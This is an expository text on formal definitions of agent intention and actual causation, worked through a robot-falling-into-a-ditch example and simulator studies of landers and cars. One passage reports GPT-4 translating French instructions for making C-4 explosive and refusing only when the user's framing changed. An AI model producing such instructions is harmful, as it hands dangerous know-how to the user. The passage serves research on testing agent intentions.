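Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how much it values each possible result.

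The definition has two steps. The first identifies the variables that the agent was trying to affect. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable O if, for some alternative action *b*,

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b*, with O held at the value it would have had under *a*

In other words, once the agent can get *a*'s effect on O without doing *a*, it no longer has a reason to prefer *a*. Sometimes this is true only if we fix several variables together, and then the smallest sufficient set counts.

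To apply this to the first robot, we need to know how bad a fall is for it. Suppose a fall is as bad as one inland detour. The expected loss is then 0.36 detours on the edge route and 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 on the inland route, so the robot takes the edge.

If we hold the fall fixed, so that the inland robot falls in exactly the weather in which the edge robot would have, the expected loss of the inland route rises to 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, and the edge is still better. The robot therefore did not take the edge to affect whether it fell. If we instead hold the length of the journey fixed, making the inland route as short as the edge, the inland loss drops to 0.04 and the robot would switch. It took the edge to avoid the detour, and the fall was unintended.

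Suppose the robot that wants to be in the ditch gains as much utility from a fall as it loses from a detour. The edge route has an expected utility of 0.36 and the inland route 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. Holding the fall fixed as it would be on the edge route raises the inland figure to −0.64, and doing the same for the journey instead raises it to 0.04, but neither is enough to make the robot switch. With both fixed, the inland route has the same expected utility as the edge route, 0.36, so the robot intended to affect both its journey and its fall. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need sets of variables to handle cases like this one. Their example is a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone.

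The second step determines which value of the variable the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. They therefore require the intended value to be the best, by the agent's own utilities, of those the agent considers possible. A robot that goes inland to avoid the ditch, and falls because both gusts come, likewise intended to affect whether it fell but did not intend the fall.

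Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternative actions the agent's choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these alternatives the reference set. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, the first robot intends to avoid a detour if the alternative is the inland route, and to get across if the alternative is staying where it is, but it doesn't intend the fall in either case.

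Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the model's variables. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five others. The person counts as intending the man's death if one variable covers both the collision and the death, but as intending only the collision if each has its own variable. This problem doesn't arise for the first robot, because falling doesn't help it cross.

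### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the rule that the intended value must be the best one. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. The user watches anything addictive or to their taste, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the algorithm, but the algorithm can't cause it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep. It does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce, even though it makes them for that reason.

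In the repaired definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another policy would make that policy at least as good. The guarantee can be limited to some settings of the noise variables, and only the smallest set of outcomes and settings sufficient to make the other policy at least as good counts. If the user would be asleep whatever the algorithm recommended, the guarantee changes nothing, so that setting is excluded. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

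The first robot's fall is still unintended, since guaranteeing falls on the inland route would only make that route worse. The robot that wants to fall will fall on either route if gusts come at both steps, so under the repaired definition it doesn't intentionally cause its fall in that weather. If it takes the edge and falls at step 1, whether it caused the fall intentionally depends on whether a second gust comes when it is already in the ditch, unless the model also records when it fell. The robot's aim can't depend on later weather, so the repaired definition is better suited to deciding what an agent intentionally caused than what it was aiming at.

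Both definitions also require knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, which are hard to identify in a trained neural network. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test instead: the experimenter guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained on levels where the coin's position varied changed course.

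At the ditch, the experimenter could make the inland route as short as the route along the edge. The first robot would switch to the inland route and the robot that wants to fall would not, although the two had behaved identically until then.

Such a test can mislead if the change affects more than the outcome. In one trial by Ward and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence may instead have made the model recognise what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

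### Reading intention off the policy

Inferring intention from the policy alone can count too many outcomes as intended. One clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent comes close to making this inference. Under that clause, an agent aims at a result if it foresaw that another available action would be less likely to cause it. This seems reasonable for someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But it also implies that the first robot aimed for the ditch, because the inland route had a lower probability of a fall. Ashton recognises that an autonomous car that strictly avoided such "aims" might never drive.

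Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a graded measure. They take a Markov decision process and compute the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any allowed policy could achieve, P(max) and P(min), along with the probability under the agent's own policy, P(agent). From these they define two quantities:

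scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention-quotient = (P(agent) − P(min)) / (P(max) − P(min))

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the event. The intention-quotient is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as any allowed policy could, and 0 if the agent makes the event as unlikely as possible. For a whole episode, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope of agency over the states the agent passed through. They also average the intention-quotient, giving more weight to states where the agent had more influence.

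If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, an episode counts as evidence that the agent intended the event when the quotient is at least 0.75, and as evidence that it did not when the quotient is 0.25 or less. Anything else is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that the parties agree on them beforehand, with stricter ones where the law requires stronger proof.

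Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since comparing the driver with a car that hardly moves would be unfair. The driver's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive.

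The method then adds counterfactual scenarios, versions of the accident in which the researchers varied how slippery the road was and where, how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and whether the truck was there. With 20 variations added to the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency had reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence of intention. The researchers also compared this driver with two others, and the thesis explains how each one worked.

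| Driver's behaviour | Scenarios used | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intended |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intended |

The results match the designs, but three handmade drivers in one kind of accident are a limited test. The thesis interprets intermediate quotients like the second driver's as a sign of recklessness or negligence. It also explains that the method can tell the first two drivers apart because a driver that is trying to hit the pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is.

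### The quotient at the ditch

In the ditch example, a robot that wants a short journey and a robot that wants to fall both choose the edge route. The highest achievable probability of a fall is 0.36, on the edge route, and the lowest is 0.04, on the inland route. The scope of agency is therefore 0.32, and the intention-quotient for the edge route is (0.36 − 0.04) / 0.32 = 1. The first robot thus gets the highest possible score for aiming at the ditch, although it only wanted to avoid a detour.

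The thresholds prevent a false verdict here because the scope of agency at the start, 0.32, is below 0.5, which makes the result inconclusive. (Averaging over the whole episode lowers the scope to 0.16, because the robot has no influence once it is in the ditch.) But this protection depends on how likely gusts are. If a gust comes with probability *p* at each step, the probability of a fall is 1 − (1 − *p*)² on the edge route and *p*² inland, so the scope of agency at the start is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The first robot would still take the edge, with an expected loss of 0.75 detours against 1.25, and its choice at the start would meet both thresholds for intention even though its reason for taking the edge had not changed.

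Changing the set of allowed policies has a larger effect. If we exclude the inland route as an unreasonable detour, only the edge remains. The scope of agency is then zero, and the quotient is 0 / 0, which is undefined. If we instead allow policies that steer straight into the ditch, the highest probability of a fall becomes 1, the scope of agency becomes 0.96, and the first robot's quotient becomes 0.32 / 0.96, or one third. This mid-range value fits a robot that accepted a risk. The comparison is informative because a robot that aimed to end up in the ditch could have driven there. But it is fair only if the robot could steer, and the robot in the ditch example makes no choices after the start.

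Adding scenarios with a shorter inland route helps, but adding ones with a different gust rate doesn't. A robot that treats a fall as only as bad as one detour takes the edge in any wind, so its quotient stays at 1. Once the inland route is as short as the edge, that robot goes inland and its quotient drops to 0, while the quotient of the robot that wants to fall stays at 1. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would also shorten the inland route.

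However, an investigator must already suspect that the detour was the reason to choose that scenario, and the method doesn't provide that suspicion. Averaging can also hide the result. If half the scenarios have the short inland route and half have the original one, the first robot's quotient is 0.5, which is inconclusive. And because the method adds scenarios only when the evidence so far is insufficient, a lower threshold for the scope of agency could prevent the useful scenario from being run. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot's choice at the start would already count as intentional.

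The quotient also ignores what the agent believed. The robot that thinks gusts are rare, the one with no wind in its model and the one that wants to fall all score 1. The thesis acknowledges this with the example of a car that misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. The car is trying to obey the limit, but the method may classify it as speeding on purpose in slow zones. The thesis argues that, for other road users, such a systematic fault is equivalent to intentional speeding.

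That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but not to say that it meant to speed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues try to distinguish intentional harm from negligence and accident, partly because they think it plausible to hold makers of intentionally harmful agents to a higher standard. Also, when two agents behave the same way in one setting, that is weak evidence that they will do so elsewhere. If a robot had underestimated the wind and a fall was as bad for it as five detours, correcting the gust rate in its model could send it inland, but the same correction would give the robot that wants to fall no reason to leave the edge.

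## Whether the choice, the gust or both caused the fall

The robot that knew the true gust rate did not intend to fall, but its choice of route may still have caused the fall. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without that choice, and the gust's role can be tested in the same way.

### Taking away one factor at a time

A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. To apply it at the ditch, we start with the weather that fits the record, in which a gust is certain at step 1 and another has a 0.2 chance of occurring at step 2. We then change one thing at a time.

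| Change | No gust at step 2 (probability 0.8) | Gust at step 2 (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | falls at step 1 | falls at step 1 |
| the robot goes inland | crosses | falls at step 2 |
| no gust at step 1 | crosses | falls at step 2 |
| both changes | crosses | crosses |

Sending the robot inland avoids the fall with probability 0.8, and so does removing the first gust. The probabilities are equal because either change leaves the robot in row 1 with one step to go. The route and the first gust are therefore both but-for causes of the fall with probability 0.8, and otherwise neither is.

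The policy and the wind are therefore often both causes. One bystander pointed to the safer route and the other to the gust, and if no gust came at step 2, both named a but-for cause. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example of a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer blames the road design, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup, and each answer is reasonable. The two figures of 0.8 add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the fall.

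In some cases, only the choice or only the gust can be a but-for cause. If the robot steers into the ditch in still air, there is no gust to remove. If both routes ran along row 1, changing the route would make no difference, so only the gust could be a but-for cause.

The result in the last column of the table is harder to accept. If a gust also came at step 2, neither the route nor the first gust passes the test, although the robot took the route along the edge and that gust pushed it in.

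### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In a standard philosophical example of this problem, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. Most people still want to call her throw the cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and this "modified" version is the one used below. An event, or several events together, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

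- AC1: the event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome would not have occurred if the event had been different and certain other variables had kept the values they actually had.
- AC3: the cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Let M be the causal model, u the values of all the noise variables, and φ the outcome. The sign ⊨ means that what follows it is true in M with noise values u, ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. X is the candidate cause, with actual value x and alternative value x′. H is the set of variables held fixed at their actual values h.

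AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ

AC2: for some H and x′, (M, u) ⊨ H = h and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ

AC3: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2

If H is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Halpern proves that a single but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition.

Holding variables fixed deals with the backup. Halpern gives each rock a variable for whether it hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, so we can hold that fixed while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays whole, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does.

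The older versions also allow H to take values it never had, such as Billy not throwing, and add a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. As a result, they can count a precaution as a cause even when the danger never arose. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in unpoisoned coffee, and the drinker survives. Under the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have mattered had there been poison. Similarly, if a robot crosses safely by the inland route on a calm day, the older versions count its route as a cause of the safe crossing. Under the modified version, the route is only part of a joint cause, together with the calm. The modified version's answer seems better, since the edge route would have been just as safe that day.

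Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

The definition determines whether one event caused another once every noise value is fixed. When some of those values are unknown, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to the possible values, which yields a probability that one event caused the other. The 0.8 for the route and the first gust is such a probability.

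### Giving the wind its own variable

This definition can't be applied directly to the gust, because the candidate X must consist of endogenous variables and the equations for the ditch example treat gusts as exogenous. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019), a paper on computing causes automatically, states that exogenous variables "cannot be part of a cause". *From Checking to Inference* (2020) treats them as given information.

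If a model represents wind purely as noise, the wind cannot count as a cause of anything in that model. An investigator could use the original equations for the crossing to test whether the choice of the edge caused the fall, but not whether the gust did. If the investigator then reported that the choice was the only external candidate to pass the test, that would be because the equations allowed no other external candidate to be tested.

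The remedy is to add an endogenous variable for the wind that copies the noise:

W(t) := U(t)

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), W(t))

All the randomness still comes from the noise variable U(t), and every probability stays the same. But we can now intervene to set W(1) to 0, which is what "had the first gust not come" means. Halpern models a forest fire in the same way. One exogenous variable determines whether lightning strikes and whether an arsonist drops a match, but each event has its own endogenous variable, so either can be a cause.

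The intervention doesn't require anyone to switch off the gust, since a screen along the path could have the same effect on the robot. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, describes exogenous variables roughly as those we take as given, and endogenous ones as those we consider modifiable. Someone rewriting the robot's policy can reasonably take the wind as given, but someone asking whether the policy or the wind caused the fall has to treat it as modifiable.

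Engineers have applied the definition to simulated spacecraft and cars, and their choice of variables has had this effect. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) studied failed landings in Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a craft must land on a pad. They trained more than 570 neural networks to control the craft's engines and ran them from various starting positions, with four wind strengths, three levels of gravity and three of turbulence. Only 11 per cent of the runs succeeded. For each failure, their program searched for a run under the same conditions in which a different decision led to a safe landing.

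In one pair of runs, a strong wind blew from left to right. Both controllers overused the right engine and sent the craft too far left, to a horizontal position of −0.32 (the pad is at 0). One controller then fired the left engine and landed at −0.02. The other fired the main engine and ended up at −0.36, off the pad. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure.

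The wind was never considered as a possible cause of the fall, because wind, gravity and turbulence were treated as exogenous. The result suggests that a better decision was available in that wind, which is useful for improving the controller, but it doesn't show whether the craft would have landed in calm air. The simulator could have helped answer that, since one of the four wind strengths was zero.

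The comparison is also weaker than a true intervention. The successful run came from a different controller, which may also have made better decisions later. The model left out the craft's angle and rate of turn, so two craft at the same position and speed may not have been in the same state. The method's main advantage is speed. By merging similar states, it processed 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while a general-purpose solver reached its 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs.

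Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, did the reverse. (A cyber-physical system is a machine controlled by software, such as a robot or a self-driving car.) They simulated a car that a neural network steered around obstacles on a track. Each obstacle had a variable that was 1 if it was present and 0 if the researchers removed it. They gave the network no variable, treating it as a black box and observing only whether the car crashed.

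For each of 32 crashes on tracks with 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles, the researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. The median size of these sets was between two and three. An explanation could not include the shape of the track, because it was exogenous, or any obstacle that the car had not observed before it crashed.

In the Lunar Lander study, the possible causes included the controller's actions but not the wind, while in the car study they included the obstacles but not the controller. (The definitions in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which concern several agents, also allow only actions as causes.) These restrictions suit the two studies' purposes, since neither was meant to compare the machine's role with that of its surroundings. But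 it would be a mistake to quote either result as evidence that the machine, or its surroundings, was to blame, because the researchers had ruled out the other answer before the first run.

### A second gust just after the fall

Suppose a wind gauge keeps running after the robot falls and logs another gust at step 2. Now W(1) = 1 and W(2) = 1, so the weather at both steps is known. The inland robot would have fallen at step 2. Without the first gust, the second would have pushed the edge robot in.

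In the simplest model, the fall is a single variable that depends on the route and the two gusts. The robot falls if at least two of these are true: it took the edge, a gust came at step 1, a gust came at step 2. In this episode all three are true, so the robot still falls if any one of them is changed. Holding the other two at their actual values doesn't make the fall depend on the third, because those two are enough to make the robot fall, so no single factor is a cause.

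Changing any two of the three does prevent the fall, so each pair is an actual cause: the edge route and the first gust, the edge route and the second gust, and the two gusts. Halpern has a similar example in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the older versions of the definition, each of the 17 votes is a cause of the victory. Under the modified version, a cause consists of eight of those votes together, since the candidate would still have won by 10 to 9 if seven voters had switched.

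For the election this seems reasonable, because the votes all count in the same way. The gusts do not. When the second one came, the robot was already in the ditch, but the single fall variable can't represent that difference. We can add it by giving each step its own variable:

Fall1 = 1 if A(1) = edge and W(1) = 1

Fall2 = 1 if the robot is still in row 1 after step 1 and W(2) = 1

Fall = 1 if Fall1 = 1 or Fall2 = 1

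In the actual episode, the robot falls at step 1 (Fall1 = 1) and not at step 2 (Fall2 = 0). To test whether the route is a cause, we send the robot inland and hold Fall2 at 0. The robot does not fall at step 1, and holding Fall2 at 0 rules out a fall at step 2, so it stays out of the ditch. The route is therefore a cause, and so is the first gust, by the same reasoning. The second gust is not a cause by itself, because without it the robot still falls at step 1, and AC3 excludes it from any joint cause.

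| Model | Version of the definition | Edge route | First gust | Second gust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one fall variable | modified | part of a cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |
| one fall variable | older versions | cause | cause | cause |
| a variable for each step | modified | cause | cause | not a cause |
| a variable for each step | older versions | cause | cause | not a cause |

The model with a variable for each step also removes the uncertainty about the verdict when nobody recorded the wind at step 2. If that step was calm, the route and the first gust are but-for causes. If it was gusty, they are actual causes with Fall2 held at 0. The investigator can therefore be certain that both were causes. The probability that the inland route would have saved the robot is still 0.8, since the chosen route can be a cause of the fall even if another route would not have prevented it.

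### An unlikely kind of gust

The verdict for the route depends on an odd scenario. We imagined the inland robot in row 1 at step 2, with a gust blowing, and stipulated that it stayed out of the ditch, even though under the model's equations the gust would have pushed it in.

Halpern discusses a similar oddity. An engineer flips a railway switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. Suppose the model has a variable for whether the train used the left track. If we hold that variable at its actual value, "no", and set the switch to the left, the train never arrives, so flipping the switch is a cause of its arrival. Halpern avoids this conclusion by requiring the imagined scenario to be at least as normal as what actually happened. It is less normal for a train to stay off the left track when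 the switch is set to the left.

One could raise the same objection to a scenario in which a gust fails to push the robot. With two gusts, a robot that ends up in the ditch by either route resembles a train that reaches the same station by either track. The objection has some force, but we can reach the verdict without that odd scenario.

We can also ask what caused the robot to fall *at step 1*. It could not have fallen then if it had taken the inland route or if the first gust had not occurred. The route and the first gust are therefore but-for causes of that fall, but the second gust is not. This test doesn't require holding anything fixed.

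Elimelech and colleagues define outcomes in this narrower way. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but the crash is a different type, so they do not accept the remaining obstacles as an explanation of the original crash. In general, they suggest classifying crashes by the obstacle the car hits. The drawback is that this changes the question, since someone who wants to know why the robot got wet may not care at which step it fell.

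A backup can also be inside the robot. Gihyuk Ko's *From Concepts to Actual Causes* applies the modified definition to the internal components of robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that control robots from camera images and instructions. In Ko's example, a toy robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away and fails if it comes within 0.3 metres of the person.

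Three components set the toy robot's acceleration. A hazard detector triggers braking when a person is in view, a suppressor blocks that braking while the robot has a task, and a drive speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre per second. The suppressor is always on, so the robot never brakes, and it gets too close to the person after 1.7 seconds.

Switching off the suppressor does not prevent the failure. The robot starts to brake, but the drive then pushes against the brakes. The speed settles at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot gets too close after 3.3 seconds instead. The suppressor is therefore not a but-for cause. But in the actual run the drive was idle, because the robot never slowed down. If we hold the drive idle and switch off the suppressor, the robot stops in time, so the suppressor is an actual cause.

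Repairing only the suppressor would still leave the robot dangerous, just as sending the other robot inland would not have saved it from two gusts. Ko also acknowledges the problem of odd scenarios. This robot would never slow down while its drive stayed idle, so the verdict is less secure. The approach is untested on real robot models, where the search for backups would have to cover millions of internal features, including inactive ones. And because the starting position, the instruction and the random seed are exogenous, only the network's components can be causes, so a gust would again be excluded.

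### Choosing the variables

The two models of the second gust represent the same weather, route and fall, but they lead to different conclusions about its cause. In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that much depends on choosing the right variables and deciding which to make exogenous, and that they have no general theory for making these choices.

Halpern and Hitchcock treat the choice of variables as partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objective, because they describe what would happen under each intervention, which people can in principle check. An investigator can choose whether the model records the step at which the robot fell, but the world determines whether the inland robot would have crossed in two gusts.

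That freedom can produce a one-sided verdict. In one version of Halpern's forest fire, lightning and a match both occur, and either would have been enough to start the fire. With only the basic variables, the lightning and the match together are a cause, and neither is a cause alone. If we add a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning", and compute the fire from that variable and the lightning, the lightning becomes a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result because someone who uses such a model is interested only in whether lightning was responsible. But a lawyer defending the arsonist would have an obvious reason to choose it. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore expect a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident to justify the model behind the claim, and the other side to be able to challenge it.

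Halpern (2014) shows that, under the 2005 version of the definition, adding variables one after another can switch an event between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even when the relations among the original variables stay the same. Under suitable assumptions about normality, though, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but never back. The second gust follows this pattern under the older versions of the definition. It is a cause when the model has a single fall variable but not when each step has its own.

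In the ditch example, there is a good reason to prefer a model with a variable for each step. According to the log, the robot was already in the ditch when the second gust came, and the simpler model omits this. The same reasoning supports an explicit wind variable whenever the wind was recorded. A model should include any recorded difference that could change the answer, but how finely to divide events remains open, since we could also model each second of the gust or each turn of the wheels.

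Normality can change what we call the cause even when everyone agrees on the variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day, unusually bad traffic makes the journey ten minutes longer. Leaving at 5:20 would also have avoided the delay, but we blame the traffic because leaving at 5:30 was routine. We can apply the same reasoning to the ditch. When there is no gust at step 2, the robot always takes the edge, while a gust comes at only one step in five. Calm air is more normal than a gust, but going inland is less normal for this robot than taking the edge, so only the gust qualifies as a cause on this account.

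However, "normal" can mean following the rules as well as happening often. If the operating manual says that robots should go inland in gusty weather, the edge route is abnormal however often the robot takes it, so it counts as a cause again. Even with a normality condition, then, the bystanders may still disagree, this time about whether to judge the robot by its habits or by the manual.

### Preventing a fall and reproducing it

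An engineer may want to prevent a failure or reproduce it for study, and these aims require different explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of obstacles as "sufficient" if the crash still happens when all the others are removed, and "necessary" if removing the set changes the outcome. In both cases, the set must include no extra obstacles.

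Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce one of the crashes, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone could not have caused it.

If the air was calm at step 2, the robot's fall at the ditch required both the edge route and the first gust. Removing either would have prevented it, so "both caused it" and "either change would have avoided it" describe the same fall. If a gust also came at step 2, any two of the three factors (the edge route and the two gusts) are enough to cause a fall, so preventing a fall means removing two of them.

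Yaacov and colleagues tested whether necessary sets help in finding a similar scene in which the car avoids the original crash. They used two driving simulators and 15 track configurations, with 100 failures for each and 15 to 19 obstacles. They kept the obstacle that the car hit in place, because removing it would have trivially prevented that crash. Each method had 400 simulation runs per failure.

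In the simpler simulator, LiteRacer, random search succeeded every time, so the causal method could not improve on its success rate. But the causal method found scenes closer to the original crash. In one configuration with 15 obstacles, their average distance from the original was 0.10, against 0.36 for random search. In the other simulator, MetaDrive, the causal method also succeeded more often than both random search and DeCaF, an existing method that learns a model of the car's behaviour from earlier runs.

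These results show how to change the track so that the car avoids the crash, but not how to repair the car's controller. The controller stays the same throughout, and it is supposed to cope with any arrangement of obstacles. The necessary set gives an engineer a clue to the situations the controller handles badly, but finding the fault still requires examining the controller's internal workings.

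All these tests treat an obstacle as either present or absent. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also consider how far an obstacle would have to move to prevent a crash. In their example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so the but-for test cannot rank them. They scored the obstacles by how small a change of position would prevent the crash, with 1 as the highest possible score. One obstacle got 0.90 and another only 0.36. The three obstacles that could reproduce the crash by themselves scored highest. For the robot at the ditch, the corresponding question would be how much weaker the gust would have had to be for the robot to stay on the path.

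## Why the same data can support opposite verdicts

The verdicts on the fall depend on the assumption that the gust that struck the robot in row 1 would also have struck it in row 2. No log of crossings, however long, can confirm this.

### Two lanes on a ridge

Suppose a robot drives along a ridge in one of two lanes, with a ditch on either side. In thousands of logged runs, robots fell half the time in each lane. Today a robot took the left lane and fell, and someone asks whether it would have fallen from the right lane too.

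At least three kinds of wind would produce this log. A sweeping gust comes in half the runs and empties both lanes. A sideways wind is equally likely to blow left or right and empties only the lane on that side. Local gusts occur independently in each lane.

| In a single run | Sweeping gust | Sideways wind | Local gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a robot would fall from either lane | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
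| a robot would fall only from the left lane | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a robot would fall only from the right lane | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a robot would fall from neither lane | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| chance of a fall in the left lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| chance of a fall in the right lane | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| chance that today's robot would also have fallen from the right lane | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

To get the last row, we take only the cases in which a robot falls from the left lane, which have a total probability of 0.5, and calculate the share in which a robot would also have fallen from the right lane. The choice of lane was certainly a but-for cause of the fall with a sideways wind, but not with a sweeping gust, which would have caused a fall in either lane.

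The three winds have the same transition probabilities, so they fit the log equally well. Assigning lanes by coin toss would not distinguish them, because each run would still show what happened in only one lane. Other winds also fit. If *b* is the probability that a run would empty both lanes, the answer is *b* / 0.5, and *b* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, because models that fit all the available data equally well give different values for it. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem remains even when an analyst knows a Markov decision process completely.

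A wind gauge in the right lane would have settled the question by showing whether a gust struck there today. Without that reading, operators could send pairs of robots along the ridge side by side. If both robots always fell or crossed together, the wind would be sweeping, and if exactly one fell every time, it would be sideways. If the gusts turned out to be local, the answer for today's robot would stay at 0.5, but it would be based on evidence about the ridge instead of a guess.

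The difficulty also disappears when the rules are known and the only random element can be inferred from the record. Buesing and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle like this, in which an agent pushes three boxes onto targets in a 10 by 10 grid. The moves are deterministic, and only the starting layout is random. At each step, most tiles look blank to the agent, whatever is on them. When the researchers' program generated layouts from scratch, many had no solution, and its estimates of other policies' scores were far off. When it inferred each layout from a full 50-step record, the estimates were accurate. However, Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference about the noise could lead an analyst to blame the agent's actions for effects the environment caused, and so to expect too much of the alternatives.

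### When the uncertainty does little harm

On the ridge, the transition probabilities leave the answer completely open. In other cases they narrow it a great deal. Let *p* be the probability of a fall on the route the robot took, and *q* the probability on the alternative. Given that the robot fell, the probability that it would also have fallen on the alternative must lie between these limits:

lowest = (*p* + *q* − 1) / *p*, or 0 if that is negative

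highest = *q* / *p*, or 1 if that is greater

The upper limit holds because cases in which both routes end in a fall can't be more common than cases in which the alternative does. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must sometimes occur together.

On the ridge, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, and the limits are 0 and 1. In the ditch example, *p* is 0.36 and *q* is 0.04, so the limits are 0 and 1/9. An investigator who knows only that the robot fell can therefore say that the inland route would have saved it with probability at least 8/9, whatever the wind was like. High fall rates can also narrow the limits. If robots fell from each ridge lane nine times in ten, the lower limit would be 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, and the robot would probably have fallen anyway.

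The layout of the crossing narrows the range for the ditch to a single value. An inland robot falls only if the wind pushes it into row 1 and then hits it there at step 2. In the same weather, a robot on the edge route would either have fallen already or be in the same spot in row 1, where the second gust would push it in. Any weather that makes the inland robot fall therefore makes the edge robot fall too, so the probability that a robot that fell from the edge route would also have fallen inland is exactly 0.04 / 0.36, or one in nine. This requires only the Markov condition, which states that the robot's position contains everything relevant to the second step.

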